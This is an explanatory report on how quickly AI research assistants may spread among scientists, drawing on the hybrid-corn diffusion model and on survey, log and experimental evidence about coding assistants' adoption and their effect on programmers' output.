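# AI research assistants in the sciences: how quickly they may spread and what coding assistants suggest

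## What an AI research assistant is and how the spread of a tool is measured

An AI research assistant is any AI tool that does part of a scientist's work, from a chatbot that explains a statistical test to an agent that runs a whole analysis. Specialised programs existed long before 2022, but Jedlička's survey of AI in science, *Quo Vadis?* (2026), dates the turning point to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which put a capable general system within reach of researchers in every discipline. Programmers adopted similar tools very quickly. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), coding agents, which write, run and correct code by themselves over many steps, spread on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, mainly between March and October 2025.

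Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, confidently predicted in January 2026 that scientists would take up AI as fast as programmers had. The Decoder reported his prediction under the headline *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*. OpenAI sells the models in question. Scientists may be slower to take up AI because a programmer can often test a program within seconds, while many scientists have to wait for cells to grow, for a field season or for patients to recover. How much that matters depends on which part of a project a tool serves, and on what "taking up" a tool means.

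### One project, step by step

A research project starts with a question and goes through reading, design, data gathering, analysis, writing and review, usually with a lot of backtracking. Other schemes have more steps, such as the eight stages in four phases of *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), but these seven are enough here. One example is the search for a drug against dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. Researchers chose this problem to demonstrate Robin, a system of cooperating AI agents from the research organisation FutureHouse.

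For help forming a research question, most scientists would turn to a chatbot, a language model that answers in conversation and leaves the user to act on the answer. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists still looking for a direction often asked ChatGPT to propose one, while those working out a specific research question typically brought their own idea for ChatGPT to refine or evaluate.

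The largest reported time savings are in reading. Robin's developers say it analysed several hundred papers in about 30 minutes and estimate that people would need 294 hours, though nobody did the reading by hand for comparison. Robin then used the literature in the design step, proposing ripasudil, an existing drug that might serve a new purpose, and a new candidate, KL001. Specialised scientific models, which each do one scientific task, can also help with design. The best-known example, AlphaFold, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence in minutes, where laboratory methods could take months or years. Its latest version also models how small drug molecules bind to proteins.

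Robin plans experiments and interprets the data, but it cannot do the physical work, so people tested the drugs on cells in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle chemicals, cells or tissue. Both candidates gave encouraging results there, but they are still a long way from becoming treatments. In an automated laboratory, robots do some of the handling. Jedlička describes ChemAgents, a language-model system that controls robotic chemistry equipment. In a search for catalysts made of five metals, it used data from 100 automated experiments to choose the best composition.

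Data analysis is mainly a job for coding agents, which can take a dataset and an idea, write the analysis, run it, look at the output and try again. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* describes scientists who also use such agents to modernise the ageing software that genomics depends on. The share of scientists' AI use that goes into analysis varies with the company whose users are studied. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Data analysis made up 33.7% of all these sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Liao and colleagues found that reading and writing take up over half of the average scientist's ChatGPT messages. The Claude figures count sessions and the ChatGPT figure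 counts messages, and the two companies' users probably differ, so neither set of figures is a good guide to science as a whole.

Researchers return to the chatbot for writing and review. Scientists seem to want AI to edit their prose more than to draft it. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), only a third of those who used AI had ever had it draft prose. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) lists a tool for virtually every research task, including Stanford Agentic Reviewer for reviewing papers, but the existence of a tool is poor evidence that many people use it.

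Some AI research assistants handle several steps of research. One kind, the scientific workbench, combines databases, analysis software and agents in a single program. Anthropic released one in June 2026 and described it in *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026). Its coordinating agent takes requests in plain language, searches more than 60 scientific databases, submits computing jobs and saves each figure with the code that made it. A separate reviewer agent checks citations and calculations. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, had early access and used it to produce about ten long literature reviews. Such reviews once took Lecoq's team up to two years each. According to Mackenzie's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Lecoq said that the reviews contained occasional mistakes and that the tool could not access papers behind paywalls. Stephen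 Francis, who studies brain tumours and also had early access, found that it refused some prompts about herpesviruses because of its biosecurity rules.

The other kind tries to do the whole project. The AI Scientist, the system described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), generates an idea, discards it if the literature already contains something too similar, runs the experiments, writes the manuscript and passes it to an automated reviewer. It can do every step because its experiments are computer programs and don't need a wet lab.

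Language models and specialised models mostly do different jobs. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) compared 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini with an inventory of over 2,600 specialised models. Scientists used the language model for general analysis, coding and manuscripts, and the specialised models for prediction, data generation and classification. One survey may therefore count a biologist who uses AlphaFold every day but has never opened a chatbot as a heavy user of AI, while another counts the same biologist as a non-user.

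### Four meanings of adoption

An adoption rate is the share of a group that uses a tool, so it depends on what counts as use. In the Anthropic survey of social scientists, 81% answered yes to "Have you previously used genAI models to aid your research process?", but only 20% of the same respondents used a coding agent regularly, meaning more than once a week. The two questions differed in the kind of tool as well as the frequency of use, and the second left out people who used agents only through desktop apps. The respondents had also signed up for a study that offered free access to Claude, so they may have been more curious about AI than their colleagues.

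People who use a chatbot every day may still do nearly all the work themselves, for example if they only ask it to fix the grammar of an abstract. Measuring how much work people hand over requires a record of who did what. Programmers have such a record, because each saved change to a project (a "commit") can carry traces of the agent that wrote it. *Agentic Much?* classes projects by the share of commits that show agent use, counting 5% to 20% as consistent use and anything above that as pervasive. Scientific papers have no such log, so studies of scientists mostly rely on what people remember or on one company's data about its own product.

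Whether the tool leads to more or better science is a separate question, and the hardest to measure. For Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers gave Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists and compared them with a control group. After six months, the 400 had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had submitted or posted no more papers. Six months may be too short for papers to appear, and a count of papers would not measure their quality.

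### Hybrid corn and the diffusion curve

Economists met the same ambiguity when they measured the spread of hybrid corn. Hybrid corn is seed from a controlled cross between inbred parent lines, and it yields roughly 15% to 20% more than the older open-pollinated varieties. American farmers began to plant it commercially in the early 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, published in *Science*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1960) drew three curves for Iowa: the share of farmers who had tried hybrid seed, the share of all corn acreage planted with it, and the share of farmers who planted nothing else. Almost no farmer planted only hybrids the first time, so the share who had tried them rose ahead of the other two measures, as it does with chatbots.

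For the main analysis, Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, chose acreage, the counterpart of how much work people hand over. Plotted against time, the share of acreage traces an S in almost every region: slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it levels off. This is the diffusion curve. Griliches described it with the logistic formula:

$$P(t)=\frac{K}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

Here *P* is the percentage of corn acreage under hybrid seed and *t* is time in years, which Griliches counted from 1940. *K* is the ceiling, the percentage at which the curve levels off. The coefficient *b* sets the speed, *a* shifts the whole curve earlier or later, and *e* is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The rate of change is

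$$\frac{dP}{dt}=b\,P\,\frac{K-P}{K}$$

so growth depends both on how much has already changed over and on how much room remains. It is fastest when *P* reaches half of *K*. A value of *b* = 1 takes a region from 12% of its ceiling to 27, 50, 73 and 88% in successive years; with *b* = 0.5 the same climb takes eight years.

The curve never reaches zero, so it has no natural starting point. Griliches therefore defined the starting date, or origin, as the time when a region reached 10% of its ceiling, which by the formula is *t* = (−2.2 − *a*)/*b*. Three numbers, the origin, the slope *b* and the ceiling, then summarize each region's history. The table shows five of the 31 states in the study. Its last column is calculated from the formula as 4.4 divided by *b*.

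| State | Origin | Speed *b* | Ceiling *K* | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | about 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Pennsylvania | about 1939 | 0.48 | 95% | 9.2 |
| North Dakota | about 1939 | 0.43 | 65% | 10.2 |
| Louisiana | about 1945 | 0.45 | 53% | 9.8 |
| Alabama | about 1948 | 0.51 | 80% | 8.6 |

The formula fits the crop statistics closely. With Iowa's numbers, it gives about 5% for 1935 and 90% for 1940, compared with 6% and 90% in the statistics.

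The study became famous for explaining the three numbers largely in terms of money. The origin depended on the seed producers. Griliches called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing" because breeders had to develop suitable hybrids separately for each locality. Companies went first to places with a dense market for seed and low costs of entry. Good hybrids for the South hardly existed before the middle of the 1940s, so it makes little sense to blame southern farmers for starting late.

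The speed and ceiling of adoption depended on how much farmers stood to gain. Griliches measured this gain by the acres of corn per farm and the yield before hybrids arrived, since a fixed percentage improvement adds more bushels on good land. Together these accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in speed between states, after an adjustment for ceilings, and about 70% of the variation in ceilings. Farmers were convinced sooner where the gain was bigger, because it was easier to notice. Where the average gain was small, some farmers never switched because they would have lost money. In marginal areas, a family might grow only enough corn for itself and a few animals, and had no use for more. A laboratory that already has more hypotheses than it can test is in a rather similar position, and the scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

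Griliches conceded a weakness in the profit explanation. Poor corn land and poor farmers were mostly found in the same places, so it was hard to tell from the data whether adoption was slow because of low returns or because of poverty or little schooling. Hybrid seed was also unusually profitable, with estimated returns in Kansas of 300% to 1,000% of the extra cost of the seed. Griliches warned against applying the numbers to other inventions.

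The formula also calls for some caution. Griliches called the curve a "summary device", a somewhat more sophisticated average, and chose the logistic over a similar S-shape mainly because it was easier to fit and interpret. He estimated the ceilings by plotting the data on special graph paper and trying values of *K* until the points fell on a straight line, which works well when most of the adoption has already happened. He noted that ceilings can also move when better hybrids appear or the market for corn improves, and AI models change far faster than seed did.

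Averages can also mislead, because adding several logistic curves together does not usually produce another logistic curve. Missouri as a whole had a speed of 0.57, but eight of its nine districts moved faster, and the three northern ones moved about twice as fast as the state. The districts had started at different dates, which stretched out the statewide curve. A single curve for all scientists would blur the differences between economists and field biologists in the same way.

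## How coding assistants spread among programmers

Programmers took up three kinds of AI tool within five years. The first was autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines while a person types. GitHub released a preview of its autocomplete tool, Copilot, in June 2021. ChatGPT arrived in November 2022, and programmers began to paste error messages into a chatbot and copy the answers back into their code. Use of coding agents grew rapidly in 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code and OpenAI released Codex. Use of each kind of tool was still growing when the next one arrived, so a single "adoption rate of AI among programmers" can hide differences in how widely each is used.

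### Surveys of programmers

The longest record comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, which added questions about AI to its annual survey in 2023. That year 44% of respondents used AI tools in their development work, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The share rose to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, when almost half of all respondents used the tools every day. But between 2024 and 2025 the share with a favourable view of them fell from 72% to 60%, and the unfavourable share more than tripled, to 20%. Perhaps many programmers found the tools useful without liking them, or felt that they had to keep up.

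These figures have weaknesses. Anyone can answer the survey, and people who visit Stack Overflow often are more likely to see it, as Our World in Data notes in *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Until 2025 Stack Overflow asked whether people used AI in their "development process", but in 2026 it asked about their "role at work" and had them tick the kinds of tool they used. A small change in the figures between 2025 and 2026 would therefore mean very little.

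Stack Overflow's 2026 Developer Survey ran for seven weeks from late June and drew 30,903 responses. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. The overview page, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), reports that 80% of respondents, apparently counting only those who already use AI daily, use it for at least an hour a day, so this figure doesn't measure how many programmers use AI at all.

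### The AI-written share of code

Surveys count the people who use AI, but the counterpart of Griliches's corn acreage is the share of code that AI writes. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) estimated this share for open-source projects on GitHub.

They trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell human-written Python functions from AI-written ones. A function is a block of code that does one job. The human examples were mostly from 2018, before capable code-writing models existed. For the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English, and a different model wrote a new function from the description. The two versions did the same job, so the classifier had to rely on differences in how people and models write. On code outside its training data, it scored an AUC of 0.96, meaning it would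 give a randomly chosen AI function a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human function 96% of the time.

The team then ran the classifier on 5 million functions from six countries, dating from 2019 to 2024. By the end of 2024 AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where most of the team works, puts the American share in 2022 at 5%. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for veterans, and men and women used it about equally.

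The gaps between countries were large. Germany and France were not far behind the United States, but the 2025 preprint by Daniotti and colleagues put Russia at 15% and China at 12%. Limited supply is part of the reason, as it was for hybrid corn in the South. OpenAI and Anthropic block access from both countries, and censorship further limits local use. The figure for China may also be too low, because many Chinese programmers keep their code on another site, Gitee.

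The 29% figure covers only Python code on GitHub, and companies keep most of their code private. But it is close to the shares that Microsoft and Amazon have claimed for their own coding, so it may be roughly right for American software in general.

### Agents from 2025

Stack Overflow's 2025 survey came early in the spread of AI agents among programmers. Although 79% of respondents used AI tools, only 31% used agents, and 38% had no plans to use them. Only 14% used agents at work every day, according to a later Stack Overflow report (2026). In a smaller Stack Overflow survey in April 2026, 59% used agents and 37% used them daily.

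*Agentic Much?* estimated that 16% to 23% of about 129,000 GitHub projects had adopted agents in 2025, based on traces that agents leave in commits, such as a signature. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, published in June 2026, found that the share of projects with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. If the two counts are comparable, roughly a third to a half of projects now show signs of an agent. The true share is probably higher, because programmers can switch the signature off.

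The highest figures come from JetBrains, a company that makes programming software. It surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily (*AI Coding Agents*, 2026).

| Date | Source | Population | What counts as adoption | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Complexity Science Hub | US open-source Python code | Share of new code that relies on AI | 5% |
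| 2023 | Stack Overflow | Survey respondents | Uses AI tools, any frequency | 44% |
| 2024 | Stack Overflow | Survey respondents | Uses AI tools, any frequency | 62% |
| End of 2024 | Daniotti and colleagues | Open-source Python code, by country | AI-written share of functions | US 29%, Germany and France 23–24%, India 20% |
| 2025 | Stack Overflow | Survey respondents | Uses AI tools, any frequency | 79% |
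| 2025 | Stack Overflow | Survey respondents | Uses agents: at all / daily | 31% / 14% |
| 2025 | *Agentic Much?* | GitHub projects | Project shows traces of an agent | 16–23% |
| April 2026 | Stack Overflow | Respondents to a smaller survey | Uses agents: at all / daily | 59% / 37% |
| May–July 2026 | JetBrains | Professional developers | Uses agents at work: weekly / daily | 90% / 68% |
| June–August 2026 | Stack Overflow | Respondents who use AI tools | Uses coding agents | 66% |

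The 2026 figures are hard to reconcile. The 59% includes occasional users of agents and the 90% excludes them, so the 90% should be the smaller number. A few months of rapid growth could explain some of the gap. The rest probably comes from differences in who answered and what they took to be an agent. JetBrains counted only people in coding jobs, set quotas for each region and reweighted the answers, which should make its sample more representative of the profession than Stack Overflow's volunteers, though it also sells coding agents. The 38% who had no plans to use agents in 2025 are close to the 41% who were not using them in the April survey, so nearly everyone who had been open to agents may have started by then. If JetBrains is right, most of the 38% had changed their minds too. Weekly use in mid-2026 was probably between half and nine-tenths.

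### One curve for each kind of tool

The logistic formula that Griliches used for corn gives a rough way to compare these curves. In this formula, ln(*P*/(*K* − *P*)) grows every year by *b*, the speed of adoption. If the ceiling *K* is 100%, Stack Overflow's figures for all AI tools from 2023 to 2025 give a speed of about 0.8, a little slower than hybrid corn in Iowa. Agent use rose from 31% to 59% in about ten months, a speed of about 1.4, and daily agent use gives about 1.5. At these speeds, going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling would take about three years for agents and five and a half for AI tools as a whole.

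These numbers are rough. Two points are too few to show where adoption will level off, and the two agent surveys had different respondents. A steeper curve for agents still makes sense, because most programmers already had an account with an AI company and some idea of what a model could do.

Individual products gain and lose users faster than the kinds of tool they belong to, so tracking a single product can give a misleading picture of AI coding as a whole. JetBrains found that the share of developers using Claude Code at work rose from 18% in January 2026 to 39% in May–July, while Codex rose from 3% to 16%. Copilot, which started the trend towards AI coding, fell from 29% to 21% in a year, and Cursor, an AI-centred code editor, fell from 18% to 12% between January and the summer.

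People also used the agents for a wider range of work. Anthropic had Claude classify the transcripts of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The data leave out automated runs, so they probably understate how much work people hand over.

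### Why the tools spread so easily

Programmers had to change very little to try these tools. Copilot was an add-on for Visual Studio Code, an editor many already used, and they accepted its suggestions by pressing Tab. A chatbot needed only a browser. Claude Code and Codex run in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Editor makers soon built these agents into their products as well, and JetBrains now lets people run Claude's agent, Codex and Copilot from the chat panel of its editors. A programmer could install a tool, give it a small job and see within minutes whether the code ran.

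The first tools were also cheap. From June 2022 GitHub charged individuals $10 a month for Copilot, well under half an hour's pay for most American programmers, and gave it to students for free. ChatGPT had a free version from the start. Programmers could begin without asking a manager or a purchasing department, and GitHub introduced a plan for businesses only later. The Science study offers some indirect evidence that individual adoption mattered. By the end of 2024, open-source contributors, who mostly choose their own tools, used AI about as heavily as Microsoft and Amazon claimed to. The two groups overlap, however, because some contributors work for such companies.

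Agents are much more expensive to run, because AI companies usually charge businesses by the token, the fragment of text that a model reads or writes. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) cites a *Fortune* report that Meta's heaviest user went through 281 billion tokens in 30 days. At public prices, that could have cost more than $1.4 million. Few people spend that much, but a large firm can spend millions of dollars a year on tokens, so management now has a bigger say in which tools are used. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 50% of senior executives used agents daily, compared with 40% of developers and 28% of academic researchers. Stack Overflow suggests that executives are now shaping which tools companies adopt, and that research settings lack the same pressure to be productive.

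The people who built the tools were programmers and could try them on their own work. Anthropic's engineers used Claude Code before the public did. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, gave its engineers an early version of Copilot CLI, a Copilot agent for the terminal, before GitHub made it generally available in February 2026. Developers would run into the same annoying faults as users, often on the same day. It is hard to say how much this sped things up, but a company that makes software for geologists, for example, first has to find geologists to try it.

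Adoption then rose in bursts after major releases. Daniotti and colleagues found that the share of American code written by AI jumped after the Copilot preview, after ChatGPT, and after GPT-4 and its contemporaries in 2023. The timing does not establish whether people responded to better models, more convenient products or publicity, since a big release usually brought all three. Hybrid corn had no real equivalent to these releases, because improved seed reached farmers over years rather than all at once.

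### How a new agent spread inside Microsoft

Surveys and traces on GitHub both miss people, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues at Microsoft had a list of every engineer who could have adopted a tool and logs that showed who did. They followed the uptake of Copilot CLI from 5 January to 29 April 2026. They left out engineers who already had access to Claude Code, since those people faced a different choice. The remaining engineers had already had Copilot's autocomplete and chat in their editors for several years.

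For each week, the team looked at the engineers who had never opened Copilot CLI and recorded who opened it for the first time. They then fitted this model:

$$\ln\frac{p_{i,w}}{1-p_{i,w}}=\alpha_w+\gamma_{o(i)}+\beta^{\top}X_i+\delta^{\top}S_{i,w}$$

Here *p* is the probability that engineer *i* first opens the tool in week *w*. The term α accounts for company-wide conditions that week, and γ accounts for the engineer's division. *X* contains the engineer's characteristics from before the rollout, such as seniority and earlier Copilot use. *S* is social exposure, the number of colleagues who had used the tool in the previous 14 days. The model therefore compares engineers in the same division and week whose social exposure differed.

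Colleagues' use of the tool mattered more than anything else the team measured. Engineers were most likely to start when many of the people who shared their manager's manager were users. If more than a quarter of that group used the tool, an engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher than if nobody in the group did. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so an increase of that size would raise a 5% chance of starting in a given week to about 14%. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's manager used the tool, and 54% higher if at least a quarter of the people with whom the engineer regularly exchanged code reviews used it.

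This roughly fits a logistic curve, in which growth depends on how many people have already adopted. It does not prove that engineers copied each other, because similar people tend to work together and the team says it cannot separate influence from that similarity. If people mainly learned by watching colleagues work, reviewers should have the largest effect, since they see each other's code every week. But the wider group had a larger effect, which gives some reason to doubt that this was the main way they learned. A push by a senior manager, or a project that suited the tool, might explain it instead.

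Other differences between engineers were smaller. Those who had used Copilot in their editor on more than 60 days in the previous quarter had 83% higher odds of trying the new agent. Engineers who wrote more code were also more likely to try it, and the most junior were slightly less likely than mid-career engineers. Years at the company made almost no difference.

Engineers who were keen to try the agent were not always more likely to keep using it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted an engineer as retained after use on at least 5 of the first 14 days. The busiest coders had 31% higher odds of being retained than engineers who had submitted no code before the rollout. Engineers who already used Copilot in their editor had been keen to try the agent, but their odds of being retained were 12% to 15% lower than those of engineers who had never used Copilot. They had a familiar tool to go back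 to. Earlier tools can thus speed up trial of newer ones but slow their regular use, which may partly explain why AI was widely used in 2025 while few programmers used agents daily.

All of this evidence comes from four months at one company, Microsoft, which sells the tool. Its engineers were also not entirely free to choose. Soon after the study period ended, Microsoft announced internally that it would end Claude Code licences for most engineers and told them to move to Copilot CLI. The researchers had stopped counting by then, because they could not have distinguished engineers who switched on instruction from those who adopted the tool by choice.

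## What coding assistants did to programmers' output

How quickly programmers adopted coding assistants does not show that they got more done with them. People who choose to use AI may already be more productive than those who don't, and researchers have no agreed unit of output. Most recent studies count pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project that a colleague can review before someone merges them into it. The count is crude, because a pull request may be a corrected typo or a month's work, but companies and GitHub record it automatically.

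### Early experiments

In controlled experiments with isolated tasks, programmers worked 21% to 56% faster with AI, according to the review of earlier work in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). Cui, Demirer and colleagues tested whether this carried over to real jobs through field experiments at Microsoft and two other large companies (*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, 2026). Each company gave randomly chosen developers earlier access to GitHub Copilot, which was then an autocomplete tool. Across nearly 4,900 developers, those who used Copilot completed about 26% more tasks, counted as pull requests.

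That figure has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Many developers who were offered Copilot didn't use it, so the researchers had to infer the effect of using it from the effect of offering it. At one company, only 44% of the developers with access had adopted it after 29 weeks (Hua 2026, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*). Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite other field experiments that found no significant change in merged pull requests.

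METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got a more surprising result in the first half of 2025. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on mature open-source projects for an average of five years. They completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

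The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They believed AI had made them 20% faster, as Quartz (2026) reported. They saved some time, but lost more to prompting, waiting and checking the AI's output, and their screens were idle for longer. They accepted less than 44% of the AI's code without changes, according to the news report *Study finds AI tools made open source software developers 19 percent slower*.

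The sample was only sixteen people, and they knew their projects so well that a tool had relatively little to offer them, so the slowdown may never have applied to most programmers. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the effect they believed the tool had on their speed and the measured effect is harder to dismiss. It is a good reason to distrust any estimate based on asking people how much time AI saves them.

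### A second trial that nobody wanted to do without AI

METR started another trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, think AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but consider their own figures unreliable.

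The main problem was selection. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers too. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held some tasks back because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, and another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once and could no longer say how long any single task had taken.

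The people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were missing from the data, so the true speed-up was probably larger than METR's overall estimate of about 6%. It is hard to say how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and arrived at about 20%, under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI.

Programmers themselves give much higher numbers. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for less important jobs that they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that would have taken days to build. METR also examined seven people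 who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value. It could see the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### Estimates from 2026

The larger recent studies use company records instead of experiments. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who also tracked the spread of Copilot CLI inside Microsoft, studied engineers there who used Copilot CLI or Claude Code in the first full week of January 2026. They predicted how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the tools from the records of colleagues who never used either one. The engineers merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. As a check, the team repeated the calculation with a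 made-up starting date in October 2025 and found an effect close to zero, as expected.

They also compared each engineer's own weeks. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks with three days of agent use than in weeks with none, and 50% more in weeks with five or more days. This evidence is weaker, because a week with many small, easy jobs would raise both agent use and the number of pull requests merged.

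He and colleagues studied an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months, and the company paid for as much AI use as they wanted. The average developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, so the company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, which is evidence that developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

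Some of that increase had nothing to do with any individual's use of AI. To isolate the effect of using AI, the team compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Only about 12% came when a developer first started, and the rest built up with use. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, though being productive may also lead developers to use AI heavily. Two stricter methods gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The team considers the company an unusually favourable place for AI, so its gains are probably near the top of what other firms could have expected at the time.

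### The Fable 5 shutdown

All of these estimates compare people who use AI with people who don't, or with themselves before they started using it. Yining Hua at Harvard asked how much the model matters once people already use an agent. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding tasks taken from real projects. Three days later the US government issued an export control directive, and for 19 days no customer could use the model. Most of its users fell back on Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69%. The timing had nothing to do with users' own work, so Hua could treat the shutdown as a natural experiment.

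Some programmers let Claude Code name its model in the description of a pull request. Hua used these descriptions to find 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The method, called difference-in-differences, measures how the first group's results changed relative to the second group's over the same days:

$$Y_{it}=\alpha_i+\gamma_t+\beta_0P0_{it}+\beta_1P1_{it}+\beta_3P3_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

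*Y* is 1 if the pull request that developer *i* opened on day *t* was merged within seven days, and 0 if not. α controls for lasting differences between developers, γ controls for anything that affected everyone on the same day, and ε is random error. *P0*, *P1* and *P3* mark the Fable 5 users' pull requests from before the release, the three days after it, and the two weeks after access returned. The shutdown is the baseline, so the effect of having Fable 5 is the average of β₁ and β₃.

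That effect was 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The same developers opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the shutdown and 5.2 afterwards, so losing the model did not slow them down either. Hua also studied 1,208 developers across five ordinary model upgrades in 2026 and found that the share of pull requests merged fell by 0.9 percentage points.

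The merge rate had little room to rise, because developers were already merging about 93% of their pull requests before Fable 5 came out. In a sample of 2,019, the author merged the change in 95% of cases, and in 90% nobody else had approved it. A merge therefore usually shows only that the author thought the work was done. The descriptions are also limited evidence, because only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model.

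Adopting an agent seems to have mattered far more than which model it ran. Hua did not compare using an agent with not using one, so the estimate for adoption comes from the Microsoft study. The number of pull requests that developers merged per week, Hua's best measure for this comparison because it has no upper limit, rose by 2.4% after a model upgrade, and the top of the interval is about 10%. The bottom of Microsoft's interval for adopting an agent is 14.5%. The comparison is rough, because Hua looked at the week after an upgrade on public GitHub, while Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed nearly four months inside one company.

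Other evidence on whether better models increase the gains is mixed. He et al. found no extra gain for AI users after any of three major model releases, though only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last one, a poor comparison group. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that gains among more than 100,000 GitHub developers followed the timing of major releases. Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. If so, a better model will matter more once people hand over harder jobs.

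### How much the user's expertise matters

In Anthropic's study of Claude Code transcripts, Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, from novice to expert. The rating depended more on knowledge of the subject than on programming skill. An accountant who has never written Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong.

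A session counted as a success only if Claude judged that the user had achieved the goal and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or an explicit confirmation. Novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or above in 28% to 33%. Anthropic adjusted these rates for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month and the subject. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without having written any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

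Most of the benefit came from moderate knowledge, and being a professional programmer added little. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. This is encouraging for scientists who know their field well but code badly. One weakness of the evidence is that a single AI model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user who writes precise instructions may look more expert and also leave clearer proof that the job got done.

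### Where the saved time went

Demirer and colleagues measured output at several stages, from lines of code to releases, the published versions of a project's software. They matched each developer who started using AI with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier, because by 2026 many supposed non-users might be using AI privately. The table gives the increase for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

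| Measure of output | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

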